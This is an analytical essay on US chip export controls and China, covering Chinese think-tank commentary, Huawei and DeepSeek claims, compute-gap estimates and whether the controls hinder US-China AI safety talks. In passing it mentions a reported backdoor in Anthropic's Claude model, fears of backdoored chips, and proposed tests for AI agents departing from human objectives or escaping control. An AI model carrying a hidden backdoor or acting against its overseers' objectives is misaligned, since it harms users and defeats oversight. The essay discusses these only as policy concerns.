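The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) makes the most detailed Chinese case against treating the H200 licences as relief. Three research assistants at the Fudan centre published it on 25 May, ten days after the Beijing summit. They say Washington has moved from blanket restriction to "selective, conditional approval", under which it had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each.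 They see licensing a limited number of second-tier chips as a compromise that lets the United States keep the Chinese market without giving China a dependable supply of advanced computing power.

The analysis objects to two of the conditions. From Beijing's perspective, giving the US government a share of the revenue would let Washington extract value from China's own data-centre construction. The requirement that chips pass through the United States for testing raises fears that someone could tamper with them or install a backdoor. The analysis presents no evidence of tampering. Its deeper objection, which would apply even if the chips were untouched, is that by accepting the tests China would recognise Washington's authority to set the rules of the supply chain.

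Trump said that China had simply chosen not to buy. The analysis responds that this confuses effect with cause, because these terms of sale help to explain China's reluctance. That argument is only partly convincing, because the same analysis says that China does not want to build critical infrastructure on a foreign supply it considers unreliable, and that domestic suppliers already had more than 41% of China's AI chip shipments in 2025. Better terms might therefore not have led to many more H200 purchases.

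The analysis then connects chips to diplomacy, calling them the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks on AI. The claim about verification is reasonable, because outsiders can check published rules and count shipments much more easily than they can verify a promise to keep AI under human control. But the test measures willingness to make trade concessions. A government could ease its chip controls to please exporters and still refuse to discuss frontier risk, or keep the controls and negotiate seriously about cyberattacks.

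The authors also do not make chip relief a condition for talks. They think China is willing to discuss AI safety, and argue that China and the United States share an interest in keeping terrorists and criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expect gradual, technical negotiations over chips, but no comprehensive relaxation of the controls.

### Whether AI safety talks should wait

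Cai, the deputy director of the same centre, had argued for limited cooperation eleven days earlier. She expects the United States to keep control of key technologies and treats this as the starting point for negotiations. In *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026), she proposes that the two governments exchange methods for testing models and report accidents to each other. They could also discuss AI in nuclear command and the loss of control over autonomous systems.

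Her conditions are reciprocity, clear boundaries and openness to other countries. China could accept shared testing formats, but not a system in which one side writes the standards and the other submits to inspection. She also rules out "intrusive audits" of a model's weights and training data.

Like the research assistants who complained about chip testing, she objects to inspection by the United States alone. This suggests that one-sided safety inspections would meet resistance in China even if Washington dropped the chip controls. If they cooperated on her terms, the two sides could agree to specific measures, such as a channel for reporting accidents, but would have trouble checking each other's most capable models.

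Her view had changed little by August. She thought advanced chips were unlikely to become a focus of cooperation soon, but limited joint work on assessing frontier models was possible. For example, the two countries could develop common tests for whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build or whether AI agents depart from human objectives.

CICIR made a similar argument on 13 May, the day Trump arrived in Beijing. *The Great Changes in the World* (2026) describes China-US relations as a "strategic stalemate" and looks for a way for the two countries to coexist. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the essay warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argues that only China and the United States can bring other countries into an effective system of governance.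 Li Yan works at CICIR, and her pessimism about the controls is consistent with the essay, because someone who expects the pressure to last for decades has little reason to postpone safety talks until it ends.

Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have taken much the same position. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (June 2024) called for more scientists and companies to take part in unofficial talks and did not mention chips. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) wrote that the two countries had made some progress on AI even as their technological competition intensified. He wants other nuclear powers to join the 2024 commitment on human control of nuclear weapons. His colleague Xiao Qian considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow projects such as joint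 exercises on AI accidents. Xiao has also argued that new restrictions damage dialogue.

Da Wei, the centre's director, called the AI rivalry "almost a zero-sum game" in a November 2026 Yicai Global interview, *China-US Ties Prove More Resilient Than Expected, Tsinghua Scholar Says*. But he expected negotiations to focus increasingly on uncontrollable AI and malicious use, where he thinks the two countries' interests coincide. Zhang Yue, a commentator, separated the issues more explicitly in Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, proposing "competitive red lines and a cooperation list". Under this plan, strict restrictions would stay on advanced chip design and military AI, while work on safety and technical standards would expand.

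Another argument for talking now is more self-interested. According to Sinification's *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (2026), Huang Ping thinks China has only a short time to secure a place in global AI governance and risks a long exclusion if it fails. On this view, China would harm itself by waiting for relief from the chip controls.

### How far such writing reveals official thinking

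Many of these scholars have close ties to the government. Fudan's international studies institute is a policy-research partner of the foreign ministry, as the heading above Cai and Wang's abstract shows. Di Dongsheng, who writes on AI strategy at Renmin University, has frequent exchanges with several ministries, according to the profile accompanying Di (2025) in *China's AI Strategy*. Wang and Jiang (2026), at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), say they hope to assist policy planning. Such ties give the scholars a good sense of official concerns but don't show whether officials take their advice.

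The connection between think tanks and the government is occasionally visible. CICIR's essay put forward the idea of "constructive strategic stability", as Shi reported in the South China Morning Post. Xi proposed the same phrase to Trump the next day, according to CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026). Given the timing, CICIR probably knew beforehand that he would. The essay is therefore good evidence of how Beijing wanted to describe the relationship, but weaker evidence that Chinese leaders share the fear it expresses about losing control of AI.

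Censorship makes a lack of published criticism hard to interpret. After the Peking University report disappeared, a scholar who thought the controls were doing severe damage had good reason not to publish that assessment. Criticism that does appear, like Cai's warning about poor substitutes, deserves more weight because it departs from the confident official account. Scholars can also add to official arguments without contradicting them. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* credits several Chinese experts with going beyond the commerce ministry's statements in autumn 2025.

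Cai also described China's position differently to foreign and Chinese readers. In China Daily, which foreigners read, she wrote that China had its own advantages "instead of playing catch-up". To Guancha, a Chinese news site, she said plainly that Chinese models trailed the best American ones and listed the country's weaknesses at length. But she supported limited safety cooperation in both places, so she was not making that argument only to foreigners.

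Foreign readers mostly see what translators and newsletters choose. Duchâtel and colleagues write that China tries to keep its doubts about chip policy out of foreign view. AI Safety in China covers experts who discuss AI risk, so it shows more interest in that risk than a random sample of Chinese strategists would.

Another problem is that much of the writing in favour of safety talks appeared during the May 2026 summit or soon after the first official AI talks in May 2024, when supporting dialogue carried little political risk. There are exceptions from early 2026, when official talks were still frozen. Zhao Hai of CASS called for the talks to resume in January, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Both were speaking to international audiences, Zhao in Davos and Fu in Munich.

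## The Chinese claim that the controls backfired

Chinese ministries complain that the chip controls harm China, but state media and company executives also say the controls have backfired. This account combines three claims: that the controls failed to stop Chinese progress, that they caused it, and that China is better off as a result. It became popular after Huawei released a new phone in August 2023, and has grown with each impressive Chinese AI model or computing system since. The achievements were real, but the people celebrating them usually left out their cost and the foreign technology behind them.

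### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale without warning on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. American sanctions had kept Huawei from releasing a 5G phone, and its share of the world handset market had shrunk from nearly 20% in 2020 to 4% in 2022, according to The China Project's *Huawei's latest smartphone defies U.S. export restrictions*. Li (2023), in *US-China tech war*, reported that the phone contained a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. Such a chip was well past the limit in the 2022 rules.

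TechCentral's *China state media declares Huawei Mate60 Pro a victory* (2023) describes state media joining a surge of national pride. A Global Times editorial quoted by SupplyChainBrain said the phone proved that America's "extreme suppression has failed" and foreshadowed the outcome of the whole tech war. Many people in China thought Huawei had timed the release to embarrass Raimondo. Global Times, however, had cited industry observers who thought Huawei might have moved up a September launch to get ahead of the new iPhone.

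China Daily's *Huawei smartphone thumbs nose at US sanctions* (2023) suggested that the sanctions were ineffective and "self-harming", but said it might be too early to treat the phone as proof that China could keep producing high-end technology.

SMIC reportedly printed the chip with imported deep ultraviolet scanners, an older kind of lithography machine. 3DTested's *Chinese Netizens Mock U.S. Sanctions Following Huawei Chip Breakthrough* adds that the process probably had poor yields, meaning many chips on each wafer did not work. Kirk Yang, a technology analyst, told Fortune (2023) that such equipment could make production take two or three times as long, and that Huawei was probably losing money on every chip. Global Voices (2023) reports that some of the doubts came from technology enthusiasts who examined the phone soon after its launch and concluded that its chip relied on old technology.

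The phone therefore proved that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips with foreign machines, but it was much weaker evidence of whether SMIC could make them cheaply, or make them at all once it had to replace those machines.

### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, then a leading American model of this type. The Cipher Brief attributes the result partly to clever engineering that made better use of the slowed links between Nvidia's H800 chips.

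State television showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sitting among academics and officials at a government symposium, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. *Divergence without divorce*, a China Daily opinion article by Chen and Chen (2025), later presented DeepSeek's R1 as an example of affordability, "reportedly trained at a cost of $5 million to $6 million".

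That figure is misleading. It comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on, and covers only V3's final training run. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments from the figure. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model.

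The chips were American too. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owned DeepSeek, had a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100s. One outside analyst guesses, in the introduction to the English translation of Yu's interview with Liang, that DeepSeek also had more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's later Hopper generation, which includes the H800. R1 is good evidence that Chinese engineers could do a lot with the chips the early controls allowed. But BIS only blocked H800 exports to China in October 2023, so R1 is a poor test of what happens once those exports are blocked.

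### CloudMatrix 384 and the models of 2026

Huawei responded to having weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend AI processors and 192 general-purpose ones across 16 racks. It uses 6,912 optical modules to let every processor communicate directly with every other, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. Chen and Chen wrote that this design gave the system "performance on par with Western alternatives".

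That is fair for the system as a whole. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100s each. At those rates, a CloudMatrix with 384 of the Huawei chips equals roughly 290 H100s, while a single Nvidia rack with 72 of the newer chips equals 180. Huawei gets 60% more computing power but needs more than five times as many chips. Cunningham's estimates also imply that the 910C uses about three times as much energy as Nvidia's latest chips to produce the same amount of text.

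The hardware also wasn't entirely Chinese. Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making about 2 million chiplets (small dies that go into a larger processor) for its Ascend 910 line, according to congressional testimony cited by The Cipher Brief.

In June 2025 People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, put an interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, on its front page. Ren said there was no need to worry about chips. *Huawei founder optimistic in face of US curbs* (Ma, 2025) reported the interview for foreign readers alongside the view that American restrictions were "ironically catalyzing" China's advances. But Ren also said that without basic research "we'll never catch up with the U.S." (translated in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, Schneider, 2025).

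In 2026 several Chinese companies released strong open models, whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek said it had optimised V4, which it previewed in April, for Huawei chips. Outside China, TechInsights' *DeepSeek V4* (2026) credited the model with GPT-5-class performance on "domestic Huawei chips that weren't supposed to work". The delivery company Meituan went further, saying it had trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips.

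Cunningham finds Meituan's account technically plausible. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters at a time, which greatly reduces the computation it needs, and Meituan's description of its memory problems fits an older Huawei chip or something similar. If the account is true, China can complete a very large training run without Nvidia chips. But LongCat performs worse than the best models, and Meituan did not disclose how long the run took or how often the machines failed.

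The evidence for V4 is weaker. Huawei chips could plausibly run the model for users and do much of the later training, but nobody has shown that they did the initial training, which needs the most computing power. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

By then Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, was thanking the United States for its export restrictions. He said Huawei would not have developed its new chip design if Washington had not forced it to, and that he was grateful for the growth of China's chip industry (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*). The state-run CGTN reported his claim that Huawei's method could get cutting-edge performance from 7-nanometre technology (Gong, 2026, *Huawei's 'Tau Scaling Law' promises high-end chip performance on mature nodes*).

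The design, called LogicFolding, stacks circuits vertically to fit more into the same area. The first Ascend AI chip to use it will not arrive until 2030, according to the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Fortune put Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC.

### What Chinese developers say

The people who build China's models describe the controls very differently. Liang told Lily Yu, a journalist for the Chinese outlet Waves, in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem. "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," he said. But he also blamed weaker model design and less efficient use of data, and estimated that because of them the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He said the real gap was between originality and imitation.

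On 10 January 2026, several leading developers discussed the gap publicly in Beijing. Tang Jie, founder of the AI company Zhipu, said Chinese successes with open models might make people think China had overtaken the United States, but "our gap might still be widening" because most American models are closed (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* gives a milder wording, that the gap "may not have narrowed".

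Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. American companies could use much of their computing power to research the next generation of models, whereas Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. He gave a Chinese company a 20% chance of leading the world within three to five years, and called that optimistic. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was much more hopeful, but he too named lithography machines and computing power as bottlenecks.

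These remarks deserve a lot of weight. Zhipu had just sold shares to the public, so Tang had a commercial reason to sound confident.

Liang's most striking comments come from a less certain source, the minutes of an investor meeting, which leaked in July 2026. In them he reportedly put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power, though two years earlier he had stressed originality. The minutes also describe Huawei's newest system as comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, with production capacity as the main constraint, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

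Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when the story broke, and Liang had a reason to stress the shortage because he was raising money to buy computers. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek then paused its next funding round, partly because the publicity had frustrated Liang.

### The gap in computing power

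Independent estimates suggest that the developers are not exaggerating the shortage. Cottier and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, used satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia to estimate its power capacity from the size and number of its cooling units. They then used Huawei's sales record to work out which chips were probably inside, and estimated that the site holds about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

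That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about 12% of Colossus 2. Only two of the other Chinese sites examined were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

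The largest sites are a poor guide to national totals, because a country can spread its chips across many buildings. Chip production is a better guide to the overall gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. This comparison leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent abroad.

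The controls are a large part of the reason. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this gap will narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then, the weaker performance of Huawei's processors will increasingly be the constraint.

Chinese developers can approach the frontier despite this gap by training for longer. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s would need around five. A company can tolerate a seven-week run, but slow chips limit its experiments more seriously, because it can try far fewer ideas before it commits to a final run.

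### Testing the three claims

China's models prove that the controls did not halt Chinese AI, but in 2022 Jake Sullivan described the American aim as the largest possible lead. To judge whether the controls achieved this, we would need to know how large the lead would have been without them, which nobody can observe. Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, suggests looking at China's chipmaking, the quality of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure.

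China has done best on models but remains years behind in chipmaking. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The controls seem to have slowed China and raised its costs without keeping its developers far from the frontier.

The controls caused the progress only if they led Chinese companies to do something important that the companies would not otherwise have done. There is some evidence of this in chipmaking. American Affairs (2026) describes ministries, local governments and companies rushing to replace foreign chipmaking equipment. Xu's thanks also support the claim, although Huawei profits from Nvidia's absence. However, China's national chip plan dates from 2014, before the controls.

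The case is weaker for AI models. Lin did say that companies short of chips have to coordinate their algorithms and hardware more closely, while rich ones can be wasteful. But one of DeepSeek's best-known efficiency techniques, multi-head latent attention, started with a young researcher's personal interest, according to Liang. Efficiency also improves everywhere. James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that reaching a given level of ability takes less and less computing power over time. Chinese engineers would have found some of these savings without the controls.

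The controls helped some Chinese companies and hurt others, so one company's experience doesn't show whether China as a whole is better off. Huawei gained customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips, while DeepSeek and Alibaba lost access to those chips. Tom's Hardware reports that many Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips in 2026, even as the government told them to buy domestic ones and had customs officers block H200s at the border.

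On AI chips, Beijing is acting as if it partly believes the controls backfired, since it now keeps out some of the chips that Washington is willing to sell. But its ministries still demand an end to the controls, which would be odd if the controls were helping China. The controls may eventually strengthen Chinese chipmaking, perhaps in the 2030s, but so far they have almost certainly hurt the developers of Chinese AI models.

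### What confidence does to diplomacy

A government that thinks it is losing has reason to fear that any agreement to limit advanced AI would preserve its rival's lead. A more confident Beijing should fear this less and be more willing to negotiate as an equal. Chen and Chen's article fits this view. In it, they praise CloudMatrix and R1, then call for cooperation on reducing AI risks and for each country to set clear red lines. But they wrote for a foreign audience, and their article is only one example.

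Confidence could also make Beijing feel that it doesn't need a deal, though this is more likely for chips than for safety. If Chinese leaders believe domestic chips will soon be good enough, Washington cannot get much in return for selling them H200s, and their reluctance to buy suggests that this is already happening. But better chips would not protect China from an AI-assisted cyberattack or a model that escapes control. China's interest in preventing such incidents should grow as its models become more capable.

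The timing of official contacts is inconclusive. Talks on AI were still frozen in January 2026, a year after R1, but the two governments had returned to the subject by May. Chinese confidence was high both times, so something else must explain much of the change.

The boasting has also affected American policy. Raimondo called Huawei's phone breakthrough "incredibly disturbing". Two weeks after the launch, Rubio (2023), then a senator, wrote to her that the phone showed the "woeful inadequacy" of the existing restrictions and the need for tougher ones. In contrast, the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that China's progress shows the controls failed and should be replaced by cooperation on safety. If Washington accepts Rubio's view, each Chinese celebration makes new controls, and another diplomatic dispute over them, more likely.

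Chinese leaders' private beliefs matter more than what their newspapers print, and they probably know about the shortage. A state AI fund invested in the DeepSeek funding round during which Liang reportedly made his leaked remarks, and Tang and Lin spoke openly at a conference in Beijing. Leaders who know they are behind might want talks to slow the Americans down, or might put talks off until China has caught up. DeepSeek, at least, chose to race. The release of Anthropic's Mythos model "spooked" it into raising $7.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026).

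## The argument that the controls reduce cooperation on AI safety

Several critics think the chip controls have made it harder for the United States to work with China on AI safety, though they disagree about what Washington should do now. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, made the strongest claim in The Cairo Review in 2025. He wrote that US policy had blocked an international safety regime for advanced AI and would continue to do so, because global guardrails cannot work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. Alvin Wang Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that "every diplomatic channel closed over chips is a safety conversation not happening". He wants narrower controls that target only military uses and threats such as biological weapons.

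Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, supported the controls when they were new. After visiting China in 2026, he concluded that they had failed and that the United States and China should negotiate over AI as Washington and Moscow once did over nuclear weapons, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). But he said he would not give up the controls unilaterally.

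The Chinese version of this argument is milder still. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), the deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua, asks that no new sanctions or technology restrictions be imposed just before a round of talks, but does not ask Washington to lift its existing controls. Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political, since experts already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings.

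These critics rely on five mechanisms, often without separating them.

### Hostile intent

The controls may persuade Chinese leaders that the United States means them harm. Mallaby asks Americans to imagine losing access to the best chips, the machines that make them, and any adviser with US connections who could help run a large cluster. He calls the controls "an act of aggression". Leaders who see them that way are likely to share Qin Gang's distrust of American "guardrails", especially limits that depend on trusting the other side to keep its word.

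Some of the best evidence comes from Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on President Biden's National Security Council. He said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing first gave the idea of discussing AI safety "a cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about the export controls. A Biden official has little reason to exaggerate the harm done by Biden's own policy. But Gewirtz also said that Beijing later agreed to talk because it realised that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had few downsides. The controls stayed in force throughout, so in this case they seem to have delayed engagement without preventing it.

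Xiao's advice about timing implies a narrower argument, that a new restriction shortly before a meeting does more damage than one that has been in place for years. Chips are also one of several irritants. Xiao lists American threats to sanction Chinese AI companies and US restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters. A Chinese national database also reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude model, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Any of these could be the reason a meeting goes badly after a new chip rule.

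### Chips on the agenda

Even if China agrees to meet about AI safety, it may spend the meeting objecting to the chip controls. Official talks are short, and each side chooses whom to send. If Beijing cares most about chips, it will send diplomats who can argue about them rather than people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the Geneva talks of May 2024 this way, with American technical experts facing Chinese foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

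ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics of dialogue think Beijing uses engagement as cover for complaints about export controls. If they are right, China used the time to talk about chips because it never wanted a safety discussion. A single meeting can't show whether this is true or whether chips crowded out a discussion that China did want, since the delegation and the complaints would look the same either way. Unofficial meetings that leave chips aside are more informative, because if participants avoid frontier risk even there, chips on the agenda can't be the reason.

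### Safety as a pretext

In a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company that has long emphasised safety, urged the US government to keep China from catching up in AI, chiefly by denying Chinese developers advanced chips. In another paper three weeks later, it proposed that the world's leading AI laboratories find a way to slow down or pause together, and said that laboratories in more than one country would have to take part. A Chinese developer who read both papers could reasonably wonder whether the proposal was meant to make everyone safer or to protect an American lead.

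In a post quoted by the news site Domino Theory, Triolo replied to the May paper that such a strategy would make technical safety dialogue "harder, not easier". In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding accepts that tighter controls might be justified despite their drawbacks, but thinks they will undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants. He is particularly concerned about on-chip verification, in which the chips themselves would help each side check what the other is doing with them. It would be hard to persuade China to accept this, because the H200 testing rule has already raised fears of backdoors there.

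The suspicion has some basis. Triolo traces the controls partly to "compute governance", an idea that became popular among AI safety researchers. The idea is that limiting access to chips is a practical way to control dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy, an early funder of AI safety work, also paid for much of the work of a Washington think tank whose former staff later shaped Biden's export controls. Company lobbying also contributed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials came to believe that whoever first built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would gain lasting dominance.

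But the people who wrote the first rule also had ordinary national security reasons. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, told Mallaby in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that officials wanted the largest possible lead over China whether or not AGI was near. The Anthropic lobbying that Triolo describes took place in 2024 and 2025, well after the first rule. Some of the same people wanted both to make AI safer and to slow China down, but that doesn't show they used safety as a pretext for slowing China.

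The most detailed Chinese attack on Anthropic's motives is Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five members of a research office there. They point out that Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public three days before it proposed the pause, and argue that a reputation for safety raises the company's value. They note that its two "red lines" for military customers, against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect people in the United States. They warn that without government enforcement, a company's call for a pause could become "a rhetorical tool in state competition".

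The article's criticism is mostly about commercial motives, though, and it never mentions Anthropic's support for chip controls. Much of the criticism it cites is also American, including a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about "fear-based marketing". Loosening the chip rules would not address any of these criticisms. A second article from Fudan University also examines Anthropic's commercial interest in the governance proposals of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

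Chinese news sites have been blunter. When Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, many outlets called it "the thief crying thief", saying Anthropic had trained its own models on data it took without permission. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* summarises the reaction as anger at a political attack presented as a security concern.

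Suspicion of Anthropic thus seems fairly common in Chinese commentary, but it comes mainly from columnists and research staff. When Chinese ministries protest against chip rules, the pretext they complain about is national security, not AI safety. Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 to safety, and senior scholars such as Cai and Xiao treat the dangers as real. Chinese leaders evidently don't regard AI safety as an American invention, but they could still distrust American proposals for dealing with the risks.

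### Fear of contact

Even if both governments want cooperation, individual experts may decide that taking part isn't worth the trouble. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly. Xiao argues that they need to be able to disagree and compare methods without creating political or regulatory problems for their employers or making their own future travel harder, and recommends meeting online or in third countries.

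The link to US trade restrictions is clearest for organisations on the Entity List. Triolo noted in The Cairo Review that Washington had blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, and that this complicated their participation in international conferences. Chinese scientists attended a 2025 meeting in Singapore on priorities for safety research, but no leading Chinese AI company did, though Triolo doesn't say the blacklist kept the companies away.

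Xiao does not specify which government researchers fear, and they may also fear their own. Mallaby blames Covid for some of the decline in travel. Some caution would remain if the controls ended, because safety testing is itself sensitive. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, told ChinaTalk that learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability might indirectly help a developer build that ability.

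### Pressure to catch up

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how governments drop safety rules for fear that a rival will get ahead. Chip controls could add to that fear in China. A developer short of chips must choose between testing its current model for severe risks and training a better one, and a government that wants its companies to catch up may let them skip the tests.

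Anthropic uses much the same theory to reach the opposite conclusion. According to Domino Theory, Anthropic argues in a May 2026 paper that if Chinese models catch up with American ones, companies in both countries will rush their releases and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. In ChinAI, he cites a theoretical model of competing AI teams that don't know each other's progress. In that model, adding a team increases the danger when capability is low but reduces it when capability is high. The model varies the number of teams, not the size of one country's lead over another, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

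China's conduct mostly suggests that the controls have not made it reckless. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin said that a government desperate to reach AGI first would have bought the H200 chips Washington offered. He added that China regulates AI more heavily than the United States or Europe. Developers still have to register generative AI services before offering them to the Chinese public, and 748 services had been registered by the end of 2025, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. Applicants report on matters such as the origin of their training data and the safety of their content, which overlap only partly with the risks of frontier AI.

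Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories test for frontier risks far less than American ones. But he attributed this to the burden of compulsory regulation, which leaves companies reluctant to add voluntary tests, rather than to a shortage of chips. Graylin's evidence also poses a problem for other critics of the controls, because the less China is racing, the harder it is to argue that the controls are making it cut corners.

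### What each mechanism predicts

The different ways the controls might reduce cooperation call for different remedies and should produce different evidence. Washington could fix a timing problem by announcing new rules after a meeting instead of before it. It could ease researchers' fears by promising not to penalise safety work, without selling China more chips. Relieving the pressure on China to catch up would require supplying it with large numbers of chips.

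| Mechanism | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent | China cancels, delays or downgrades talks soon after a tightening, blames the controls, and returns after an easing. | Talks go ahead as planned within days of a new rule. |
| Chips on the agenda | Chinese summaries of safety talks dwell on chips. Technical experts attend, and discuss frontier risk, when chips are off the table. | Chinese participants avoid frontier risk even where nobody raises chips. |
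| Safety as a pretext | Chinese officials reject a proposal from an American company or government but accept a similar one from the United Nations or Chinese scientists. They cite lobbying for chip controls as a reason. | Officials judge such proposals the same way whoever makes them. |
| Fear of contact | Organisations on the Entity List attend fewer meetings than similar unlisted ones, and experts cite legal risk. | Listed organisations keep attending, or attendance falls equally for both groups. |
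| Pressure to catch up | Chinese companies with the fewest chips do the least safety testing, and regulators relax the rules for them. | Companies with plenty of chips test just as little, and regulators add requirements. |

### Whether Beijing would otherwise have engaged

Most of this argument assumes that Beijing would have engaged more on AI safety without the controls. The exception is the pressure to catch up, because a company short of chips might neglect safety testing whether or not its government wanted talks.

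Mallaby, who describes the missed opportunity most fully, says that in 2022 Washington could have worried chiefly about China obtaining powerful AI, or about terrorists and rogue states obtaining it. By focusing on China and making it the enemy, he argues, Washington gave up the chance to recruit China to help keep powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire replied that Beijing distrusts arms control and would not have cooperated in good faith.

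Mallaby's evidence comes from eight days in China and about 30 conversations, in which people raised AI safety without prompting. This surprised him because friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect indifference. But he was promoting a book about Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, who often warns about AI risk, so his hosts had an obvious reason to bring it up. He acknowledged to The Wire China that his translator had cautioned him that this was an elite conversation and that the Communist Party had little wish to do anything but accelerate. Interest among researchers and executives in 2026 is also weak evidence of what the government would have done in 2022.

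Official Chinese thinking about frontier risk was still at an early stage long after the first controls. Sheehan said a government-backed safety framework from 2024 had very little on frontier risk. The 2025 version covered misuse and loss of control at greater length, but people involved told him they didn't yet know what they thought about these issues. Even in September 2026, Xiao complained that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed talks.

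Chinese interest therefore grew while the controls were in force, though it might have grown faster without them. The early rules probably prevented less cooperation than Mallaby suggests, because Beijing had not yet worked out what it wanted from safety talks. New restrictions could prevent more cooperation now that Xi is calling for AI to stay under human control and his negotiators may have specific proposals.

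## The argument that the controls do not prevent cooperation and may help it

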